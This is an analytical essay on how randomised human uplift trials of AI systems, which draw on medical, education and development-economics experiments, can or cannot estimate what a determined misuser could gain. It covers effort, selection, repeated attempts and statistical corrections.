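# What trials with cooperative participants can show about determined misusers of AI

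## What a trial assumes and how a misuser differs

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups, give one the AI system, leave the other with ordinary tools such as a web browser, and compare how well each group does. They use this method to test whether an assistant makes programmers or lawyers more productive, and also whether it would help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Researchers cannot enrol terrorists or let volunteers carry out an attack, so in misuse studies students, professionals or other stand-ins work on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

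Companies and governments use the results of these trials to decide which models to release and with what protections. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, traces demand for this evidence to the EU's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most capable models, to state laws in New York and California that require public reporting of safety evaluations, and to developers' own safety policies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes those policies as if-then commitments, under which a company withholds a model or restricts access to it, for example to verified users, if the model crosses a set threshold in biology or hacking. OpenAI, for example, has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance"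 with biological threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same novice could have done without the model, which only a comparison group can show. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful output from a model, usually lacks such a group.

### How a randomised trial works

Suppose researchers recruit 200 biology students and give them a harmless planning task with a deadline. A computer assigns 100 to the AI arm and 100 to the control arm. The control arm keeps its internet access, because a person without the AI system would still have it.

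*Random assignment* makes the two arms alike, apart from chance differences, in keenness, skill, patience and even traits that nobody thought to measure. If the students chose for themselves, the keener ones might pick the AI system, and their keenness would be mistaken for an effect of the software. Medicine has used random assignment for more than 75 years, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the reporting guideline for medical trials, treats this balance between the arms as the method's most important advantage.

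Each student has two possible results, $Y(1)$ with AI access and $Y(0)$ without it. Researchers see only one of the two, so they cannot calculate the effect on any single student. They can, however, estimate the *average treatment effect*, the mean of $Y(1) - Y(0)$ over everyone in the trial, by subtracting the control arm's average result from the AI arm's. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that an average near zero is compatible with large gains for some people and losses for others.

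The subtraction assumes that one student's assignment does not affect another student's result. A student in the AI arm breaks this assumption if she passes on what she learned to a friend in the control arm. A control student who opens a chatbot at home on her own initiative does not break it, since nobody else's assignment has affected her result, but she has taken the treatment that the trial meant to withhold from her, which researchers call contamination. Both problems normally shrink the measured effect. Contamination is less of a problem in drug trials, since a patient in the control arm can rarely get hold of an experimental drug. The treatment in an AI trial is often a free website, and one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected far more cheating for that reason.

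Some participants also ignore what they have been given. If half of the AI arm never opens the assistant, an *intention-to-treat* analysis still counts all 100 students in the arms they were randomly assigned to. A *per-protocol* analysis counts only those who kept to the rules. People do not keep to the rules at random, so dropping those who don't brings back the differences that random assignment had removed, even if it seems fairer to the AI system. *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects* gives a medical example in which patients who faithfully take a new heart drug may also be the ones who take their blood-pressure pills, and the new drug then gets credit for the pills' effect. For the same reason, medical guidance generally prefers intention-to-treat as the main analysis.

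### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

*Uplift* is the change in performance that AI access causes, which can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids the word as a main label because it presumes an improvement. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer for the same reason, but keep the term because it is widely used.

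In the invented trial, 5 of the 100 control students finish the task and 15 of the 100 AI students do. Stated as a difference, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Stated as a ratio it is 3. (If half of the AI arm never touched the assistant, and access did nothing for those students, the whole gain came from the other half. The effect among actual users is then 10 divided by 0.5, or 20 points. This estimate keeps the benefit of random assignment, which a per-protocol comparison loses.)

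The difference between two rates and the ratio between them can give very different impressions of an effect. A rise from 50 students in 100 to 60 is a difference of 10 percentage points but a ratio of only 1.2. A rise from one person in a thousand to three in a thousand is a ratio of 3 but a difference of only 0.2 points. The CONSORT commentary therefore recommends reporting both whenever the outcome is yes or no, and warns that doctors and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they are given only the ratio.

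Vaccaro and colleagues nonetheless use the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as their main measure. They argue that because the ratio has no units, it allows a gain in accuracy to be compared with a gain in speed. When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

I would be careful with both points.

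Marks on a quality scale have no natural zero, so the ratio of aided to unaided scores will be lower under a marking scheme that gives 20 points to anyone who hands in a plan than under one that gives none, even for the same work. An infinite ratio can also come from luck. If one unaided person in twenty can do the task, a control arm of ten will contain no successes about 60% of the time, making the ratio infinite if anyone in the aided arm succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues' review lists studies by the developer Anthropic with eight or ten people per arm.

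Researchers also disagree about which error is worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a strict threshold for new claims, accepting a false alarm in only one of every 200 trials of a useless system, because early mistakes set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues accept one in 20 because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would worry a safety team, such as a ratio of five.

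### Five departures

Most research on people working with AI measures the average improvement for typical users, whereas a study of misuse aims to estimate the most a determined person could gain. The students in the invented trial attended, followed the rules and then left. A real misuser differs from them in at least five ways, each of which conflicts with a particular feature of the trial.

| What a misuser does | Trial feature it upsets |
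|---|---|
| Chooses how hard to try, and whether to start at all | Researchers recruit the participants and set the hours and pay |
| Picks the best people for the job | The result is an average over everyone, and participants work separately |
| Tries again after failing | Each person has one deadline and one recorded result |
| Changes approach when a safeguard gets in the way | Everyone in the AI arm receives the same fixed system |
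| Has to avoid being caught | The work is legal, open and free of penalties |

Effort here means the time, money, attention and persistence a person chooses to spend. Some developers' policies describe misusers who would make a great deal of effort. The start-up Magic's, for example, describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Volunteers give what the study asks of them, and the public often cannot find out how much that was. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that developers' reports can leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week. Studies usually try to increase participants' effort by paying them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends using pay to bring participants' motivation close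 to that of the persistent people in the threat model. It also warns that bonuses may tempt participants to break the study's rules, so a trial that imitates a misuser's drive more closely may also have more rule-breaking.

Selection matters because a group can succeed even if its average member would fail. In the invented trial, 85 of the 100 AI students failed, but a group might still succeed if it could identify one of the other 15 and give that person the job. A group would also encourage its members to share what they find out, while a trial tries to prevent such interference between participants.

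A student who fails is finished with the trial, but a misuser may try again. To allow for this, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) proposes a rule of thumb that the number of participants in the AI arm should be about one divided by the chance that the misuser gives up after a failed attempt. A misuser with a 1% chance of quitting after each failure would make about 100 attempts on average if none worked, so the arm would need about 100 participants. The rule is crude. If each participant has a 1% chance of success, there is only a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 will succeed. One person trying 100 times also differs from 100 people trying once, because that person may learn along the way or keep making the same mistake.

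A safeguard is anything that limits misuse of a released model, such as refusals, filters, monitoring or account bans. A trial needs its treatment, including these safeguards, to stay constant, which researchers already find difficult. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, working on a cybersecurity study, noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update and worried that results collected over three months would not be comparable. Researchers can respond by freezing the model version. A misuser who meets a refusal can rephrase the request, switch to another model or give up on AI for that step, so their access to AI differs from that of participants in the trial's AI arm. The difference is larger for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot monitor use or withdraw access.

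Unlike the other differences, the risk of being caught may well make a trial overstate what a misuser can do. Students in a trial don't face this risk, so they can ask a supervisor, order materials in their own names and leave a record of everything. Vaccaro and colleagues include detectability among the 18 features they propose for comparing a harmless stand-in task with the dangerous one. In their worked example, which uses made-up scores between 0 and 1, the two tasks differ by 0.6 on detectability, by 0.4 or more on the other three features related to risk, and by no more than 0.2 on everything else. The overall similarity is still 0.78, which their formula converts to an 88% chance that the stand-in is valid. An overall score like this can hide a large mismatch on the features that make the real task criminal.

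How much each difference matters depends on who the misuser is, and developers are often vague about that. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor (the kind of person or group an evaluation is supposed to represent) from the safety policies of twelve developers. The descriptions range from people with "basic technical backgrounds" to well-resourced expert teams, while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe a threat actor at all. Zhang argues that a trial can be realistic only with respect to a particular threat actor.

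### What random assignment still guarantees

A trial can be valid even if its participants hardly tried. Random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of idle students in each arm, so the difference between the arms is still the effect of AI access on the students in the trial, working as hard as they actually did. Researchers call this *internal validity*, and leaks between the arms or uneven dropout can destroy it. The assignment itself may also change how hard students work. Control students who know that others have AI access may get discouraged, or work harder out of rivalry. The difference then includes those reactions, but it is still a true effect of the assignment on those students.

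*External validity* is the separate question of whether the effect holds for other people, tasks and settings. Random assignment does not help answer it, because volunteers are assigned to arms at random but not drawn at random from the population of interest. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* notes that patients enter medical trials as they happen to arrive at the clinic, so applying the result to other patients takes further assumptions. *Randomised trials in context* reports the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's argument that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of the people in it, but that separate evidence is needed to show it will help people elsewhere. Volunteers in a medical trial at least come from the same broad group as the patients the doctor wants to treat, whereas volunteers in a trial of AI misuse may not overlap with misusers at all.

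The overall result of the invented trial is consistent with very different effects on persistent students, the ones who most resemble determined misusers. Suppose 20 of the 100 students in each arm are persistent, and that without AI, 5 of those 20 finish and none of the other 80 do. With AI, 15 of the persistent students and none of the others might finish, a gain of 50 percentage points for the persistent students. Or 5 of the persistent students and 10 of the others might finish, which is no gain for the persistent students. In both cases, 5 students finish without AI and 15 finish with it, an uplift of 10 percentage points and a ratio of 3. The researchers could tell the two cases apart if they had measured persistence before the trial began. Sorting students afterwards by hours worked would be unreliable because the assistant may have changed how long they kept going, which would bias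 the comparison in the same way as a per-protocol analysis.

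## Effort in drug, school and economics experiments

In 1980, results from the Coronary Drug Project showed medical researchers that sorting people by how well they followed instructions can badly mislead. The trial compared five medicines with a placebo in 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. The men joined between 1966 and 1969 and took up to nine pills a day. Every four months a clinician inspected their pill bottles to judge how many they had taken.

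### Men who took their placebo

One of the five medicines, clofibrate, was meant to improve blood fat levels. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, a commentary on the history of medical trials, reports five-year mortality of 18.2% in the clofibrate group and 19.4% in the placebo group, a gap that chance could easily explain. But within the clofibrate group, 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% of their pills died, compared with 24.6% of those who took fewer. Anyone who preferred a per-protocol analysis could have concluded that clofibrate saved lives as long as people took it.

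The investigators then split the placebo group in the same way. Among men who took their placebo faithfully, 15.1% died, compared with 28.2% of those who did not. The placebo contained no drug, so the faithful men must have differed from the others in some way that affected survival. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial hardly reduced the gap.

If the investigators had compared the men who took clofibrate faithfully with the whole placebo group, they would have credited the drug with saving more than four men in every hundred. Comparing the faithful men in each group gives death rates of 15.0% on clofibrate and 15.1% on placebo, which matches the main result, but researchers cannot rely on this method. The James Lind Library commentary explains that patients on a real drug may stop because of side effects, while patients on a placebo may stop because they notice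 no benefit, so the people who remain in the two groups may differ.

The trial had already screened its participants for cooperation by giving every candidate a placebo for two months and admitting only those who took at least 80% of it. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* reports that 33.5% of the men in the clofibrate group and 32.7% in the placebo group still fell below that level later. Screening volunteers for an AI trial in the same way would probably remove the least reliable people, but it would not guarantee that the rest kept trying.

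Later trials found the same pattern. In the Aspirin Myocardial Infarction Study, which also enrolled heart patients, about 22% of those who took their pills unreliably died in both the aspirin and the placebo group, compared with 5% to 6% of those who took them reliably.

For decades, many researchers took the Coronary Drug Project as proof that no analysis could correct for differences in adherence. The epidemiologists Murray and Hernán disagree in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018). In an analysis they published in 2016, they adjusted more carefully for the men's condition at the start and also for what happened to them afterwards, because a man whose heart gets worse may stop taking his pills and is also more likely to die. Their method gives extra weight to men who kept taking their pills when others like them tended to stop, so that these men stand in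 for the ones who stopped. In the placebo group, this cut the gap in death rates between men who took their pills and men who didn't from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 7.0.

Their 2018 analysis used a better definition of adherence and estimated the gap at 0.01 points. But its interval, from −12.2 to 13.2, is wide enough to include the original gap, so the 2016 result is the stronger evidence. Both analyses relied on unusually detailed records. The investigators had measured 39 characteristics at the start and kept recording most of them at every visit. To make a similar correction, an uplift study would need to record how far each participant had got, where they were stuck and when they started to become discouraged.

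That record matters because participants in a long trial make repeated decisions about using the AI. *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects* notes that only conditions at the start can affect who follows the instructions for a single vaccination, whereas later events can also affect who keeps to a treatment that lasts for months. A student who stops using an assistant in the third week may have stopped because of what happened in the second. Many medical trials still make no correction for this. *Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects* (Cole, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) lists recent trials that reported unadjusted per-protocol results.

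### Pupils paid for a test

A maths test requires sustained concentration, which is much more effort than taking a pill. *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2017) measured how much of that effort pupils hold back when nothing depends on the result. The study was motivated by PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that has no consequences for the individual pupil. In the 2012 PISA maths rankings, Shanghai came first and the United States 36th.

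The researchers built a 25-minute test of 25 questions from past PISA papers and gave it to 447 pupils at two American high schools. Just before the test began, each pupil in the treatment group received an envelope of 25 one-dollar bills. The money was theirs, but they would lose a dollar for every wrong or missing answer. The control group received no reward. Neither group knew about the money beforehand, so it could change how hard pupils worked during the test but not how much they had studied.

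American pupils in the control group averaged 10.22 correct answers, and the money added between 1.36 and 1.59, depending on which pupil characteristics the analysis adjusted for. In Shanghai, where pupils received roughly the same sum in local currency, it added about a quarter of a question, which could easily be chance. The first Shanghai sample had only 280 pupils, and the team returned in 2018 and raised it to 656. The published version, *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2019), reports the same contrast between the countries. The team registered the trial in December 2018, after collecting the data, so the registration is no evidence that they chose their analysis in advance.

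Much of the American gain came from questions that unpaid pupils had left blank. In the second half of the test, the money raised the share of questions attempted by about 10 percentage points. The share of attempted questions that pupils got right also rose, by about 4 points. Guessing alone would have lowered that share, so paid pupils seem to have thought harder as well as answered more.

The gains were largest among pupils whose expected scores were close to the American average. The weakest pupils also attempted more questions when paid, but they didn't get many more right, probably because they didn't know the material. Shanghai pupils hardly changed their behaviour, and the researchers think this is because they were already doing their best. The Shanghai control group averaged 20.50 out of 25, which left less room for improvement. But in the 2017 data, the largest gain in Shanghai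 was at the best school, the opposite of what a ceiling on scores would produce.

Extra pay can therefore fail to raise performance either because people are already trying as hard as they can or because they lack the knowledge to turn effort into results. Researchers running an uplift study would want to know which, because in the first case the trial has probably measured what its participants can do, while in the second a more capable person might still respond to a stronger motive.

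Gneezy and colleagues also estimated that if American pupils tried as hard on the real PISA as they did for money in the experiment, the country's maths score would rise by 22 to 24 points, moving it from 36th to 19th place. This assumes that results from two schools, neither chosen to represent the nation, would carry over to a different and longer test. Even if the true gain were half as large, a good part of the apparent difference in ability between countries would be a difference in effort on the test.

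### The full return and the measured effect

Economists who test products in poor countries regularly find that people accept a product and then don't use it. In one savings experiment, 45% of the people for whom researchers opened a bank account never deposited any money. A disappointing result from such a trial could mean that the product is no good or that too few people used it properly.

Chassang, Padro i Miquel and Snowberg (2010), in *Selective Trials*, published in revised form as Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg (2012), in *Selective trials*, set out a model that separates the two explanations. Their example is a product for treating drinking water at home. The probability that a person stays healthy is

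$$\Pr(y = 1) = q_0 + R\,e\,\tau$$

Here $y = 1$ means that the person stays healthy, and $q_0$ is the chance of staying healthy without the product. The treatment $\tau$ is 1 for people who receive the product and 0 for the control group. Effort $e$ is 1 for someone who uses the product carefully and 0 for someone who does not. The *full return* $R$ is the gain for a person who has the product and makes the effort. Someone who receives the product but leaves it in a cupboard has $e = 0$ and gains nothing.

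People don't know $R$, so they act on what they believe it to be. Write $R_t$ for the return that a particular person expects and $c$ for what the effort costs them, for instance the trouble of carrying treated water when away from home. They make the effort only if $R_t \geq c$. In the treatment group, then, the average chance of staying healthy is $q_0$ plus $R$ times the share of people who try. In the control group it is $q_0$. Subtracting one from the other gives the effect that an ordinary randomised trial measures:

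$$\text{measured effect} = R \times \Pr(R_t \geq c)$$

Suppose the full return $R$ is 0.40, so the product raises a careful user's chance of staying healthy by 40 percentage points, but only 30% of participants think careful use is worth the trouble. The trial then measures an average of 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. A much weaker product with a full return of 0.12 would give the same result if everybody used it carefully. In medicine, $R$ is called the *efficacy* of a treatment and the measured average its *effectiveness*.

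Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different cases. A health ministry that hands out the product to a similar population, without changing anyone's mind about it, should expect 0.12. A person who is certain to use it carefully should expect 0.40, more than three times as much. If a determined misuser resembled the careful user in this model, the average from a trial in which most people hardly tried would understate what he could gain.

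If researchers could see who had tried, they could divide 0.12 by 0.30 and recover 0.40. The same correction turned 10 points into 20 for the students who used the assistant in the invented trial. A computer can record whether a student opened the assistant, but it is much harder to record whether she checked its answers, asked good follow-up questions or thought about the task on the way home. Chassang and colleagues assume that researchers have already measured everything they can, and that $e$ is the part of effort they cannot see.

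The model also explains how a useful product can keep a bad reputation. If people believe it does little, they make little effort, the trial measures a small effect, and the published result seems to confirm their belief. Beliefs about AI systems can change quickly, so a trial whose participants expect little from the assistant may be weak evidence of how much it helps people who have since learned how useful it can be.

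### Recovering the full return from what people will pay

Chassang and colleagues' solution is to let participants influence their own chance of receiving the product, at a price, while keeping some randomness. They call this a *selective trial*. One version uses a procedure that the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964, known as the BDM mechanism:

1. Each participant names the highest price that she would pay for the product.
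2. A computer draws a price at random.
3. If her figure is at least as high as the price, she gets the product and pays the price drawn. Otherwise she joins the control group and pays nothing.

She does best by answering honestly, because her figure determines whether she buys but not what she pays. If the product is worth $6 to her, saying $8 could oblige her to buy it for $7, and saying $4 could make her miss the chance to buy it for $5.

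Some of the prices must be zero or negative, so that even people who would pay nothing sometimes receive the product, and some must be higher than the highest sum anyone named. Chance then decides who gets the product among people who named the same sum, so researchers can compare those who got it with those who didn't, as in any randomised trial.

In the simple model, people are willing to pay $R_t - c$ if that is positive and nothing otherwise, so anyone who names a positive sum intends to make the effort. Suppose that 1,000 people take part, that the chance of staying healthy without the product is 0.20, and that 300 people expect the effort to be worthwhile and name a positive sum. Among those 300, 60% of those who get the product stay healthy, compared with 20% of those who do not, a difference equal to the full return of 0.40. Among the other 700, 20% stay healthy with or without the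 product. The average effect over all 1,000 is 0.12, as in the ordinary trial, so the researchers lose nothing by asking if the trial is large.

Any procedure that gives people a reason to be honest about how much they value a product must also give those who value it more a better chance of getting it. In a small trial, this fills the treatment group with enthusiasts and the control group with sceptics, leaving few people to compare at each price. Researchers can limit this by weakening the link between a person's answer and her chance of treatment, but that also weakens her reason to answer carefully.

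Another version starts everyone at a 50% chance of treatment and lets them pay to raise it. If nobody values the product at more than $100 and one participant values it at $40, the paper's formula leads her to pay $4 for a 70% chance. Her expected gain is $24 (70% of $40, less the $4), compared with $20 in an ordinary trial with a 50% chance. The larger gain might persuade some people to join who would otherwise refuse to let chance decide.

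### Blind trials and bonuses

The amount people will pay is a less reliable sign of effort when a product also helps casual users. Chassang and colleagues extend the model by splitting the return into $R_b$, which every user gets, and $R_e$, an additional return that only careful users get. A person might now offer a lot for the water product because she thinks occasional use is enough, so a high offer no longer shows that she will use it carefully.

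In medicine, a placebo can help separate the two returns because what patients believe about their treatment can differ from what they are getting. In a blind selective trial, each patient learns only her probability of having the real treatment, and this probability varies from patient to patient. A patient told she has a 5% chance will see little reason to change her habits. Some patients with that same 5% chance do have the real treatment, and comparing them with those who don't gives $R_b$, the return without effort.

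Researchers then need to know who would make an effort if they were sure of being treated. They can find out by comparing what a person would pay for certain treatment with what she would pay for a 50% chance of it. If she would behave the same way in either case, the 50% chance is worth half as much to her. If she would work harder when sure of treatment, the chance is worth less than half, because she would either waste effort on a placebo or make too little effort to get the full benefit of the treatment. To find $R_e$, researchers give the real treatment to people who would work harder when sure of it, and compare their outcomes when they are sure of getting it with their outcomes when they think it very unlikely.

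Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, argue that ordinary blind trials, in which every patient has the same chance of getting the drug, are poorly suited to detecting benefits that depend on the patient's own behaviour. They analysed six existing drug trials and, according to a summary by Caltech, proposed a "two-by-two" design to measure such benefits. They found no sign of such benefits for the antidepressant imipramine, according to Princeton's *"Gold-Standard" Clinical Trials Fail to Capture How Personal Behavior Changes Influence Treatment* (2015).

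For treatments without a convincing placebo, Chassang and colleagues propose the incentivised version, in which participants know which group they are in but receive a bonus or pay a penalty if they succeed. A large enough penalty cancels the value of success, so nobody has a reason to try, and the difference between the groups is again $R_b$. A bonus raises effort. A person offered a bonus $w$, as a fraction of what success is already worth to her, tries if $(1 + w)R_{e,t} \geq c$, where $R_{e,t}$ is her expected return to effort.

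In the paper's numerical example, effort can take any value, not just 0 or 1, and people work harder the more they expect effort to achieve. Three different products all produce a measured effect of 25 percentage points. In the table, the bonus is as large as the value of success ($w = 1$), which doubles everyone's effort. The last column applies the same formula to a person whose effort is 1.

| Gain from casual use | Extra gain at effort 1 | Participants' effort | Effect with no bonus | Effect with bonus | Gain for a person at effort 1 |
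|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 12.5 | 50 | 0.25 | 25 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 12.5 | 25 | 0.50 | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

*Gains and effects in percentage points.*

Researchers cannot tell the three products apart with an ordinary trial, although a person who works at effort 1 would gain 37.5 points from one and 62.5 from another. They can distinguish the first product from the other two by offering a bonus. To separate the second from the third, they have to ask participants what they would pay for the product with and without a bonus. The answers show how much people expect effort to achieve, and therefore how much effort they will make.

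### How far the model applies to AI misuse

The incentivised design looks promising for uplift studies, since researchers could raise the bonus for finishing the task and see whether the measured effect grows. The mathematics isn't specific to water or medicine, and the paper suggests that the same reasoning applies to firms and schools testing new methods. But trials of AI misuse differ from the water example in several ways, some of which change the conclusions.

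In an uplift study, unlike in the simple model, effort matters in both arms. The simple model gives people in the control group no product to spend effort on, so their results do not depend on how hard they try. In an uplift study, the control group has the internet and a deadline, and a hard-working student may well finish the task without AI. Chassang and colleagues' general model allows for this by making success depend on treatment and effort together and by assuming that untreated people make some effort of their own.

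Write $q(\tau, e)$ for the chance of success, $e_0$ for typical effort in the control arm and $e_1$ for typical effort in the AI arm. If, for simplicity, everyone in an arm makes the typical effort, the measured uplift has two parts:

$$q(1, e_1) - q(0, e_0) = \big[q(1, e_0) - q(0, e_0)\big] + \big[q(1, e_1) - q(1, e_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is what the AI system adds for a person who works as hard as the control arm did. The second is what people gain because access changed their effort. A determined misuser works at some higher level $e^*$ whether or not he has AI, so his uplift is $q(1, e^*) - q(0, e^*)$, which appears in neither bracket.

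Suppose an AI assistant makes the work less discouraging, so that 50% of students who have it keep going until the deadline, compared with 30% of control students. In both groups, 30% of those who keep going succeed and nobody else does. The success rates are then 15% with the assistant and 9% without it, an uplift of 6 percentage points and a ratio of about 1.7. A person who would have kept going anyway gains nothing from the assistant.

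Researchers in Tanzania gave farmers either modern or traditional cowpea seed. In one experiment the farmers knew which seed they had, and in another neither they nor the field staff knew. *Behavioral responses and the impact of new agricultural technologies* (2014) reports that changes in the farmers' effort explained the entire effect measured in the first experiment.

The assistant might also make people lazier. Students who receive a plausible-looking plan in ten minutes may hand it in unchecked, whereas a misuser whose freedom depends on the plan would have reason to check it. The trial would then understate how much the assistant can help him. In the simple model, the measured effect cannot exceed the full return, because at most 100% of people can try. But if effort affects results in both arms, the trial average can be higher or lower than a determined person's gain.

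The lack of a placebo makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of participants' effort. Participants would soon notice that a fake chatbot was useless, so researchers cannot give one to the control arm to keep everyone equally hopeful. They could hide which of two working models a participant is using, but that would measure the difference between the models, not the difference between having AI and having none. Researchers also cannot repeat the check that exposed the misleading clofibrate result. If students who used the assistant heavily did better than those who used it lightly, there would be no group of faithful users of a fake assistant to compare them with.

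Bidding for access also works less well, because many AI systems are free or cheap and some participants already have subscriptions, so a low bid may mean only that a person has access already. Chassang and colleagues recognise a related problem, that poor people may bid little for something they want badly. They suggest instead measuring how long people will queue or how much tedious work they will do. They also warn that bidding may cause contamination, if it prompts high bidders who end up in the control group to look for the treatment elsewhere.

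Even an honest bid might identify the wrong people. In the water example, the only effort that counts is careful use of the product, so wanting the product and intending to work hard go together. In an uplift study, a skilled participant might bid little for the AI system because she expects to manage without it, and then work harder than anyone else. Her bid reflects how useful she thinks the system is, not how badly she wants to finish the task.

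The remaining difficulty is motive. In the incentivised model, a misuser has a very large $w$, meaning he values success so much that almost any effort is worthwhile. A student doing a harmless stand-in task gains little from finishing it apart from some satisfaction. If she also receives the same fee whatever happens, she is close to the participant whose reward for success the researchers have cancelled, for whom the model predicts the least effort. Paying her for success brings her closer to the misuser, but it is not obvious that any sum of money would make her behave like someone devoted to a cause.

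Experiments in schools give reasons to doubt that rewards can reproduce the motivation of determined misusers. In *The Behavioralist Goes to School*, Levitt, List and colleagues (2016) found that immediate rewards substantially raised pupils' scores on low-stakes tests. People who plan attacks may work for months without any reward. Rewards can also weaken existing motivation. Wagner and Riener offered German pupils non-monetary rewards for a test and found that rewards fixed in advance crowded out intrinsic motivation among pupils at academically selective schools. This effect was weaker when pupils chose their own reward.

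Money also affects only what participants can still change when they hear about it. The American pupils learned of their 25 dollars moments before the test, so they could concentrate harder but could not learn more maths, and the weakest gained very little. A strongly motivated misuser could spend months learning the relevant science before attempting the task, and a bonus announced on the first morning of a trial cannot reproduce that preparation.

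## Selection, repeated attempts and the number of people who try

A group that sets 20 people to work on the same task needs only one of them to finish it. If each person has the same chance $p$ of success, and nobody's result affects anybody else's, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from which $p$ can be estimated. In the trial, 153 novices worked for eight weeks on harmless laboratory tasks. Of the 77 with AI access, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. If 20 people tried independently, the probability of at least one success would be 0.66 at the AI group's success rate and 0.74 at the internet-only group's rate.

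Both figures are very imprecise. A standard 95% interval for 4 successes in 77 is about 2% to 13%, which means the chance of at least one success in a group of 20 could be anywhere from 34% to 93%. The 8-point gap between the two groups is no evidence that AI makes things worse, since it comes from a difference of one person.

The formula also changes what a given uplift means. Suppose AI raises each person's chance from 1% to 3%.

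| People in the group | At least one success without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 45.6% | 27.4 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 99.8% | 13.2 | 1.2 |

A group of 20 gains the most in absolute terms. A lone individual gains little, and a group of 200 would probably have succeeded without AI. A developer who sets a threshold for worrying uplift, as either a ratio or a difference, has to assume how many people the threat actor has.

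### Twenty people or twenty attempts

The 5% success rate in the biology trial is a novice's chance of finishing within eight weeks, including retries. Participants could repeat each task as often as they liked, and those who succeeded at growing cells needed a median of four attempts without AI and three with it. The calculation above therefore describes 20 people who each work for eight weeks, not one person who tries 20 times.

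More attempts per person and more people trying would have the same effect if everyone had the same ability. But two populations could have the same average chance of success per attempt, 5%, with ability distributed differently. In the first, everyone has a 5% chance. In the second, one person in ten has a 50% chance and the rest have none.

| | Everyone at 5% | One in ten at 50%, the rest at zero |
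|---|---|---|
| 20 people, one attempt each | 64% | 64% |
| One person, 20 attempts | 64% | 10% |
| 20 people, 20 attempts each | Almost 100% | 88% |

*Chance of at least one success, for people picked at random.*

Unequal ability does not change the chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen people succeeds when each tries once. It greatly lowers the chance for one randomly chosen person who keeps trying, because nine times out of ten that person cannot do the task at all. In general, if the chance of success on one attempt, $p$, varies from person to person, the chance that a random person succeeds within $n$ attempts is $1 - E[(1-p)^n]$, where $E$ is the average over people. This is never more than $1-(1-E[p])^n$, the chance if everyone had the average $p$.

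Participants in the biology trial seem to have differed a lot. Hong and colleagues' figures imply that 14 of the 76 control participants finished a DNA-assembly task and 9 finished a task that involved producing a harmless virus. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, one or two people would have finished both, but at least five did. In the AI arm, the expected number is about two, and at least four people finished both. Some of this excess comes from the 25 participants across both arms who left early or missed too many sessions, but willingness to attend is also a difference between people. Hong and colleagues also found that statistical models that gave each participant a separate skill level predicted the results much better than models that treated participants as interchangeable.

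Twenty recruits may also be less independent than the formula assumes. Friends who took the same course share gaps in their knowledge. People who rely on the same AI system may all receive the same wrong answer, so 20 of them could behave more like one person trying 20 times. This is a practical concern because the models in the biology trial often gave wrong answers on the DNA-assembly task.

Persistence matters as well as ability. If a person has a chance $p$ of succeeding at each attempt and a chance $q$ of giving up after each failure, the chance of ever succeeding is

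$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success ($p$ = 5%), a person with a 50% chance of giving up after each failure eventually succeeds about 10% of the time. That rises to 21% if the chance of giving up is 20%, and to 84% if it is 1%. An AI system that made failure less discouraging could therefore double a person's chance of eventual success without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

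### When failure teaches nothing

The formulas so far hold $p$ constant, which assumes that people learn nothing from failing. A person whose chance stays at 5% per attempt has a 40% chance of success within ten attempts. If the chance rises by one percentage point after each failure, this becomes 63%. If the person makes the same mistake every time, ten attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

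In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of learning in three large sets of records: 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, start-ups backed by venture capital, and 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations between 1970 and 2017. They counted an attack as a success if it killed at least one person, and measured performance by the number of people wounded.

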